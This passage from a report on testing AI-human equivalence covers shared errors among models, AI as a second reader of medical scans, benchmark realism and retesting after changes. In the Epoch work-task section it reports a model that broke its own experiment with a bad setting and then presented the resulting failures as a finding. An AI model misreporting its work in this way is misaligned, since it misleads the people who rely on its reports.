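A better solution is a reference based on information that the AI did not use, such as a biopsy or a three-dimensional scan for an AI that reads X-rays. Hiding the AI's output from the readers who create the reference prevents incorporation bias, but they will still miss whatever the X-ray doesn't show.

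When a better test is too expensive to give everyone, researchers can give it to a sample of patients and adjust the results statistically, as Alkhattab and Bokhary suggest. The sample has to include cases on which the AI and the experts agree, because researchers who check only the disagreements will miss the errors that both made.

Later outcomes are another independent reference. If the AI and the radiologist both clear a patient who has a large tumour a year later, they probably both missed it. But the outcome has to fit the claim. Two of the 44 dental studies labelled X-rays by the result of treatment three and nine years later, which tests whether software can predict a treatment's success, not whether it can detect disease.

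Using readers from another institution can remove errors that come from local habits, such as a hospital's tendency to measure blurred tumours 4 millimetres too large, but not errors that come from the image or from training shared by the whole profession. No test based only on human labels can detect those shared errors. When no better reference is available, researchers should report agreement with experts and not call it accuracy.

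### Ten copies are not ten experts

Suppose ten experts each measure something with an error variance of σ². If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/10. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the errors cancel less, and the variance for N experts is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Independent experts would produce this variance if there were

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

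of them. This is the effective number of judges, and it has the same form as the earlier formula for test questions that share a reading passage. Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones. Adding more judges helps very little, because N_eff can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
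| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An AI that is equivalent to one expert can be much worse than a group of experts when it replaces the group. Suppose experts and an AI each have a typical error of 5 units, but the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, while the errors of several copies of the AI have a correlation of 0.8. The average of ten experts typically errs by about 2.2 units, and the average of ten copies by about 4.5. A study that compares the AI with one expert at a time would not reveal this difference.

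Asking a model the same question repeatedly and averaging its answers removes only part of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimates of quantities. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around an average that was often wrong, and no number of repetitions would correct that average. Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors in the answer key could explain only a small part of this, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' common error by only about 5%.

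Large studies of multiple-choice questions also show that models share errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models with a different measure and also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved.

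Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority vote was right 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

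People share errors too, but apparently less often. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on three versions of the task, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favours people, because answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. If that majority is wrong or the question is debatable, models that give a different but defensible answer are all marked wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

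The correlation seems to be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research with different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

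The effective number describes how well errors average out, not how often every judge is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the excess is unlikely to be chance. On those 17 problems, no method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have produced a correct one.

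Using models from different companies reduces shared errors a little. In Chen's smaller experiment on a mix of subjects, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. In Kohli's panel, however, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

Shared errors also affect the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters might have rejected them too. But if one model misjudges an applicant, others are likely to as well, and comparing one model with one recruiter cannot detect this.

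If an AI system is going to replace a group, researchers should compare it with the whole group, such as by comparing the planned system's answers with the combined answers of ten human experts. The equivalence margin should then apply to combined accuracy. The system may need only one copy of the model, since nine more might add very little.

### The AI as a second reader

Many hospitals have two people read each scan, so that one can catch what the other misses. If both have an error rate of p, the chance that both are wrong on the same scan is

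p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, both readers are wrong on 1% of scans when r = 0 and on 5.5% when r = 0.5. The second reader catches 90% of the first reader's errors when r = 0 but only 45% when r = 0.5, though each reader's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Error consistency is a widely used way to measure this overlap. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare how people and image-recognition software make mistakes. It is

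κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two readers who are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases by chance. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate readers, κ is the same as r.

Geirhos and colleagues showed people and 16 neural networks the same altered pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes. The networks' mistakes were more alike than the people's were. In two of the three experiments, the consistency between the networks' mistakes and the people's was close to zero. This made the networks bad models of human vision, but a person and one of these networks would have caught many of each other's errors.

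Goel and colleagues point out that the measure counts two different wrong answers as a match, and their own measure corrects this by counting them as different. The distinction matters for checking because two readers who give different wrong answers still disagree, and the disagreement alerts someone to the problem.

#### When different errors are an advantage

An AI that shares few errors with experts may fail a test of case-by-case equivalence because it often disagrees with them, but sharing few errors can also make it a better second reader. The table shows this trade-off for an AI and an expert who are each wrong on 10% of cases. The last column gives the approximate number of cases a study needs for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies differ by less than 5 percentage points, calculated with the formula for paired tasks.

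| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Cases needed to show equivalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 620 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 430 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 310 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 120 |

An AI that makes the same errors as the human reader is the easiest to prove equivalent and the least useful as a second reader. If two human experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, replacing one expert with an equally accurate AI could reduce or increase the number of cases that both readers get wrong, depending on whether the AI's error correlation with the remaining expert is below or above 0.3. Comparing individual accuracy would give the same result in both situations.

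Independent errors create more disagreements, which an arbiter must settle. In the example, an AI with an error correlation of 0 creates five times as many disagreements as one with a correlation of 0.8. The benefit of independent errors also depends on how well the arbiter decides. If the arbiter is always right, the only errors left are the cases that both readers get wrong. If the arbiter guesses, half the disagreements end in an error, and the final error rate is 10% regardless of the correlation.

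Accuracy still matters. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases, and a hospital can choose between two checkers. One is wrong on 5% of cases and has an error correlation of 0.5 with the AI, so it and the AI are both wrong on 3.8%. The other is wrong on 10% and has a correlation of 0.2, so it and the AI are both wrong on 2.8%. The less accurate checker is better here, and at the same correlation it would stay better until its error rate reached about 16%.

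Gorbett and colleagues found that a lower correlation between models' errors sometimes has little practical benefit. They had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose slightly.

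They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Researchers give both models a statement and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must have made an error together. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. The count misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because these look like confident, correct answers.

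#### Double reading of eye photographs

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI as a second reader on 6,904 photographs of the retina. Three specialists had read every photograph separately, and the researchers used these readings to reconstruct two procedures. In the first, two specialists read each photograph and the third settled disagreements. In the second, the AI and one specialist read it and another specialist settled disagreements. The final answer in either procedure is the majority opinion of its three readers.

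The AI reduced human readings per photograph from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11. The table gives each procedure's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy photographs it cleared). The AI results vary with which two specialists took part.

| Disease | Sensitivity, specialists only | Sensitivity, with AI | Specificity, specialists only | Specificity, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9% to 96.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% to 100% |
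| Blocked retinal vein | 98.2% | 98.5% to 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2% to 95.0% | 100% | 97.8% to 99.7% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the AI halved the reading work without a significant loss for the first two diseases. For diabetic retinopathy, the estimated sensitivity was slightly lower with the AI in all three combinations, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equivalence. Every combination also passed a non-inferiority test done after the fact, with a 5-point margin taken from trials of similar software. But the specialists missed 2.6% of diabetic retinopathy cases, and that margin would allow a procedure that misses 7.6%.

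The results show that the AI tended to miss cases of diabetic retinopathy that specialists also found difficult. The specialists overruled 90% to 97% of its false alarms but caught only 17 to 20 of the 37 cases it missed. Judging by how many photographs they flagged, each specialist found roughly 90% of cases or more. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, two specialists would have agreed on the right answer in about 80% of the cases it missed, instead of about half.

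A more sensitive reader does not always make a team more sensitive. For macular degeneration, the AI alone found 92.9% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the specialists. When the AI worked with the two specialists who flagged the fewest photographs, the team found only 84.2%, because the specialists outvoted the AI on cases it had spotted. The most sensitive combination found 95.0%, but it also had the most false alarms.

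The comparison probably favours the specialists, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, because the same three people helped to create the reference standard. When all three agreed, their answer became the reference, so the study marked the AI wrong if it alone was right.

#### Bleeding on head scans

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, studied 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The first radiologist missed 24 of these and an AI made by the company Aidoc missed 17, so their sensitivities were similar (86.4% and 90.3%). The AI found 17 of the 24 bleeds the radiologist missed, and both missed the other seven. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about two. From these counts, the correlation between their errors is about 0.26. The radiologist and the AI together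 would have found 96.0% of the bleeds, about the same as the second radiologist who reviewed the scans (95.5%).

Another product in the study found 63.6% of all bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the first radiologist had missed. If its errors had been independent of the radiologist's, it would have found about 15.

The 96.0% is based on the assumption that the radiologist accepts every correct alert from the AI and dismisses every false one. The Aidoc system flagged 39 scans without bleeding, so the radiologist would have had to distinguish the 17 missed bleeds from up to 39 false alarms. Bleeds that both radiologists and all three AI systems missed were also not counted. Järlevi and colleagues treated the 3,517 scans on which all five reported no bleeding as normal, without checking them again. Any bleeds on those scans would lower all the sensitivities.

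In both the eye and head-scan studies, the radiologists and specialists worked without seeing the AI's answer, but in practice a checker often sees it. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* gave readers the AI's output while they looked for abnormalities. Their overall performance improved greatly, but when the AI missed an abnormality, they followed its wrong answer 70% of the time. Agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%, partly because they were using the same advice. An error correlation calculated from separate readings will therefore be too low for a clinic where the second reader sees the AI's answer first.

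## When the cases or conditions change

An AI can match radiologists on the scans in a study but fall well short of them on a hospital's scans, even if neither the AI nor the radiologists have changed. A claim of equivalence applies to a particular system, human baseline and set of cases, and it can become false if any of them changes.

### The mix of cases

Suppose an AI is 2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists on easy scans and 12 points less accurate on hard ones, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. In a hospital where 80% of scans are easy, the overall difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.8 points, which is within the margin. In a specialist clinic where only 40% are easy, it is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 12 = −6.4 points, which is outside the margin.

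The general formula follows from the definition of an average. Let w_k be the share of cases of kind k, and let a_k and h_k be the AI's and the humans' accuracy on that kind. Overall accuracy is Σ w_k a_k for the AI and Σ w_k h_k for the humans. Subtracting one from the other gives

θ = Σ w_k (a_k − h_k) = Σ w_k θ_k

where θ_k is the difference on cases of kind k. In the example, θ = 14w − 12, where w is the share of easy scans. The AI equals the radiologists when about 86% of scans are easy, and it reaches the margin when half are.

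A researcher who recorded which scans were easy can use the formula to predict the result at another hospital, but with less precision. Suppose the study had 800 easy scans and 200 hard ones, and that only one of the two, the AI or the human baseline, was right on 10% of the easy scans and 40% of the hard ones. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2.9 to +1.3 percentage points for the original mix. For the clinic it runs from −10.8 to −2.0, which is twice as wide because the 200 hard scans now count for 60% of the result.

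An AI that is equivalent to radiologists on each kind of scan separately is also equivalent on every mix of those kinds, because the difference between them on a mix is a weighted average of the differences on each kind and cannot lie outside their range. Showing equivalence separately on easy and hard scans with a 5-point margin takes about 340 easy scans and 1,370 hard ones, if the true differences are zero.

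The formula can't account for kinds of case that the study left out, because it has no θ_k for them. If the hospital's mix stays the same except that 10% of its scans are of an untested kind, such as scans of children, the overall difference stays above −5 unless the AI is more than 43 points worse on that kind. So a few unfamiliar cases will rarely pull the average below −5, but the AI could pass on average and still do much worse on children's scans. The formula also assumes that θ_k is the same in both places. A new scanner could change the difference on every kind of case, and reweighting the old results would not reveal it.

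Comparisons between models also depend on the mix of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

### Commutability

Clinical chemists have studied a version of this problem in which the test material differs from the real cases. Laboratories often check their instruments with manufactured control samples, which are stable and cheap. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that a control is commutable if the results of two measurement methods are related in the same way for the control as for real patient samples. A control that is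 commutable for one pair of methods may not be for another.

Two methods for measuring a hormone may both read 100 on a control that contains 100 units but disagree on patients' blood. If the blood contains a related substance that the control lacks, and only the newer method detects it, the newer method might read 110 where the older one reads 100. A laboratory that compares the methods only on the control will miss this difference. Conversely, an additive in the control can disturb one method, so that two methods look different although they agree on every patient.

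Assessing commutability therefore requires patient samples. In the vitamin D study *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, each laboratory measured 50 single-donor samples along with the reference materials. The traditional analysis fits a Deming regression line to the patient results from two methods and draws an interval around it that should contain 95% of such results. A material is commutable if its result falls inside the interval. This rule has the same weakness as a margin scaled to human variation, because two methods that disagree erratically on patient samples produce an interval so wide that almost any material falls inside it.

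The alternative is to calculate the difference in bias. If the newer method reads 10% higher than the older one on patient samples but agrees with it on the control, the difference in bias is 10 percentage points. The researcher compares that figure, with its uncertainty, to a limit set in advance, which makes this an equivalence test of the material. The test takes a lot of data. In the simulations for *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials*, which assumed a true difference of 10% and a limit of 20%, reaching about 80% power took 80 patient samples measured three times each and 40 measurements of the control.

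Like any margin, the limit needs a justification. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* derives it from natural biological variation. But according to *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*, laboratory scientists have not agreed on how to set it.

Control materials often fail to be commutable, and the resulting errors can be large. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* examined the controls in a Chinese quality programme. They were commutable for three of seven pairs of tests by the traditional analysis and for five of seven by the difference in bias. The average error caused by the material ranged from −42% to +12%. In *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, commercial controls and pooled human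 serum, which is blood without its cells, were non-commutable or inconclusive on all five portable glucose meters. Whole-blood samples made by the researchers were commutable on three or four of the five.

### Benchmark items and real work

A benchmark item resembles a manufactured control. It usually has clear wording, all the necessary information and an answer that is easy to grade, whereas a real task may have none of these. Applying commutability to AI evaluation is an inference from clinical chemistry, but it gives a precise meaning to the worry that benchmarks are unrealistic. Suppose people succeed on 80% of both the benchmark items and a sample of real tasks. The benchmark is commutable for the AI and those people only if the AI also has the same success rate on both. An AI that succeeds on 80% of the items but 60% of the real tasks would look equivalent to people on the benchmark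 and be 20 points worse on the real tasks.

To test this, researchers would need scores for people and the AI on both the benchmark tasks and the real tasks. They would then estimate θ_benchmark − θ_real, which corresponds to the difference in bias. A result for one model would not carry over to another, because commutability is specific to the pair being compared.

Existing results suggest that the difference can be very large. In OpenAI's GDPval, graders rated GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index makes nearly the same comparison on real freelance projects, including architecture, video, audio and 3D design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 on that index. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%. The two tests also use different judges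 and different software around the model, so the gap doesn't reflect realism alone.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, so 100% means the task can safely go to the AI. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Every task at that level still failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work.

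Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under study. A model can't make this mistake on a benchmark whose designers have already chosen the setup. Hong and colleagues also note that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises the AI's score but not the human baseline.

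In November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the Epoch index, with Fable 5.2 scoring 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they scored 82% and 65% on Epoch's work tasks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

The 17-point gap between the two models is less certain than the contrast suggests. If the test again had about 11 tasks, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34. The human baseline is also a standard for acceptable work. Nobody reported how often Epoch's employees meet every requirement on the first attempt, so the results show how far the models are from that standard but not how far they are from the average employee.

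### Do people and models lose accuracy together?

A change of conditions can undermine a claim of equivalence if it affects people and AI differently. A well-known early example comes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but a 2020 follow-up study found that trained people were about equally accurate on both. Those classifiers are long obsolete, and a change can also hurt people more than AI. In the HumanVQA experiments, allowing people only a glimpse of each image lowered their accuracy so much that most of the models beat them.

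Campbell, Petrie and colleagues (2025) report a more recent test, on heart ultrasound, in *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*. They used the Us2.ai program that Tromp and colleagues had validated on recordings from a core laboratory. Campbell's team used version 1.4.1, but the earlier paper gives no version number, so the two versions may not have been identical.

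The patients were certainly different. The earlier study drew on clinical trials. Its participants had an average age of 57 and a regular heart rhythm, and most had heart failure with a low ejection fraction. Campbell and colleagues enrolled 867 people in Glasgow whose family doctors suspected heart failure. Their median age was 77, more than half were obese, a third had a history of irregular heartbeat, and only 6% turned out to have a low ejection fraction. The same sonographer scanned each person twice in one visit, first with a handheld device and then with a full-size machine on a cart.

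After the switch to the handheld device, human readers could measure the ejection fraction about as often as before, but the software could measure it much less often.

| Share of scans with an ejection fraction | Cart machine | Handheld device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 77% | 61% |
| Human readers (average of two) | 77% | 76% |

On the cart, the software looks like an average reader. On the handheld it is 15 points behind, although the two human readers also differed, scoring 83% and 69%. The order of the scans may explain part of the drop, because the sonographer always used the handheld first and may have got better pictures the second time. Experts took all the images, and Campbell and colleagues expect a novice to get fewer usable ones.

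When the software did return an ejection fraction, it agreed with people about equally well on both devices. The table gives the individual equivalence coefficient (IEC) for both studies, which set the same limit of 0.25 on the upper end of its 95% interval.

| Measurement | Core laboratory, 2022 | Cart, 2025 | Handheld, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ejection fraction | about −0.36 (pass) | −0.39 (pass) | −0.40 (pass) |
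| Volume of the full left ventricle | −0.81 (pass) | 0.04 (fail) | 0.61 (fail) |
| Thickness of the heart's rear wall | −0.04 (pass) | −0.44 (pass) | −0.70 (pass) |

All 23 measurements had passed in the earlier study. In Glasgow, 11 of 18 met the criterion on the cart and 3 of 11 on the handheld, one of them right at the limit. The paper counts a twelfth on the cart, but its interval extends to 0.35. In several of the failures, the estimate was below 0.25 but the upper end of the interval was not. The measurement with the best score in the core laboratory failed in the clinic, and the one with the worst score improved.

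The human baseline had changed as well. One reading came from the sonographer in a working clinic and the other from a core laboratory, and their ejection fractions differed by 6.5 points on average. The software's handheld values differed from the laboratory's by 5.2 points. The IEC for ejection fraction therefore passed partly because the two human readings disagreed as much as they did.

The main result was 93% accuracy in detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less, with the clinic's cart reading as the reference standard. It covers only the 445 patients who had both values. The published rates imply that 31 of them had a low ejection fraction and that the software found 19. A program that labeled every heart normal would also have been right 93% of the time. The sensitivity of 61% is more informative, though its interval runs from 42% to 78%.

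The clinic measured a low ejection fraction in 41 patients, so the software gave no handheld value for about ten of them. If every patient without a value went on to a full scan, the procedure would still miss 12 of the 41. Given how much the human readings differed, a second sonographer might also have missed some of those 12. A claim of equivalence would have to compare the software with a second sonographer on the same patients.

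### A new version, prompt or tool

The system in a claim of equivalence includes the model's instructions, its tools and the software that passes information between them, and changing any of these can matter more than changing the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard program, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, than with one that preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the better result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

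TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second program even with its reasoning turned off. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the standard program. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol's score depended heavily on the program. In one game where no leading model had passed the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

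It isn't obvious which program gives the fairest comparison with people. Human players remember their earlier thinking, which is a reason to use the program that preserves the model's reasoning. A claim about use, however, should be tested with the program that users will have. The company that serves the model can also affect its score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the developer MiniMax found a gap of 23 points on one benchmark between its own interface and standard ones. A hospital that validates a model through one supplier and buys it from another is therefore using a different system from the one it tested, even though the model is the same.

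### A baseline that moves

The human baseline can change too, partly because people use AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Suppose professionals score 80% on their own and 90% with an AI's help, and a new system working alone scores 82%. The system is equivalent to the unaided professionals within a 5-point margin, but it scores 8 points lower than the AI-assisted professionals who now do the job. Company safety thresholds that compare a model with an employee have the same problem.

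Changes in the human baseline can also make the AI look better. If doctors follow an AI's suggestions, their readings become more like the AI's, and the two will agree more closely in a later study even if the AI has not improved. If doctors lose practice and their unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, an AI that stays at 78% goes from worse than the doctors to better. Researchers can separate these effects only if they have kept the original doctors' answers and also test current doctors with and without the AI.

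The tasks people do also change. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Dropping such tasks makes sense if the aim is to test what people still do, but it lowers the measured score. If a model averages 65% over 11 tasks and scores 100% on one of them, removing that task reduces its average to 61.5%. A series of such tests could show AI staying at two-thirds of the human standard while it takes over one task after another.

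### Testing again after a change

Clinical laboratories face small changes all the time, because each new lot of reagent (the chemicals an instrument uses up) can shift the instrument's results. Before using a new lot, a laboratory typically measures some patient samples with both the old and new lots and checks that the results differ by no more than a preset limit.

Comparing each lot only with the last one would let small shifts accumulate, as in the chains of successive drugs discussed earlier. Proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment, helps to catch these shifts by having an outside body send the same samples to many laboratories and compare their results. How well this works depends on whether the samples are commutable. *Standardization in laboratory medicine*, a study of Spanish programmes, lists the reference materials behind its tests. Of seven entries for materials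 made from serum or tissue, one is marked as commutable, two as non-commutable and four as unproven. When the samples aren't commutable, an organiser can still compare laboratories that use the same method, but agreement among them doesn't show that the method is right.

Drug regulators apply equivalence tests to changed products as well as to new generics. The FDA's final bioequivalence guidance covers amendments and supplements, which companies file to change an application or an approved product. Since late 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so that changes within the plan need no new application. This suits AI software, which changes often, provided that the plan specifies the tests and margins before the new version exists.

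Testing successive versions for equivalence takes more tasks per version than testing one. Suppose a developer tests ten successive versions on fresh tasks at the 5% level. If every version were worse by exactly the margin, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but with the 5-point margin and 20% disagreement used earlier, it raises the number of tasks each version needs from about 685 to 1,190. Each test still has only 80% power, so ten truly equivalent versions would all pass just 11% of the time. A 90% chance that all ten pass takes about 2,100 tasks per version. A developer who instead reruns a failed test until the version passes loses all protection against wrongly declaring it equivalent.

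Few developers could pay people to answer 2,100 new tasks for every release. A cheaper design is to measure the humans once, then compare each new version with the one tested against them, using many more tasks with known answers. If the original study's standard error was 1.7 points, and the old and new versions differ on 10% of 10,000 further tasks, the combined standard error is still about 1.7. Every new version is compared with the same original, so the comparison doesn't drift. But any error in the human study carries over to every later version, and the further tasks have to be of the same kinds as the original ones. The developer also needs new tasks from time to time, because tasks it has used to tune its models no longer give a fair test.

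A hospital can detect some changes without comparing the AI with people again. It can track what share of its scans are hard, how often doctors overrule the AI, and how often the software returns no answer. The Glasgow clinics could have seen the software's yield fall from 77% to 61% on the first few hundred handheld scans, before anyone had measured a heart by hand.
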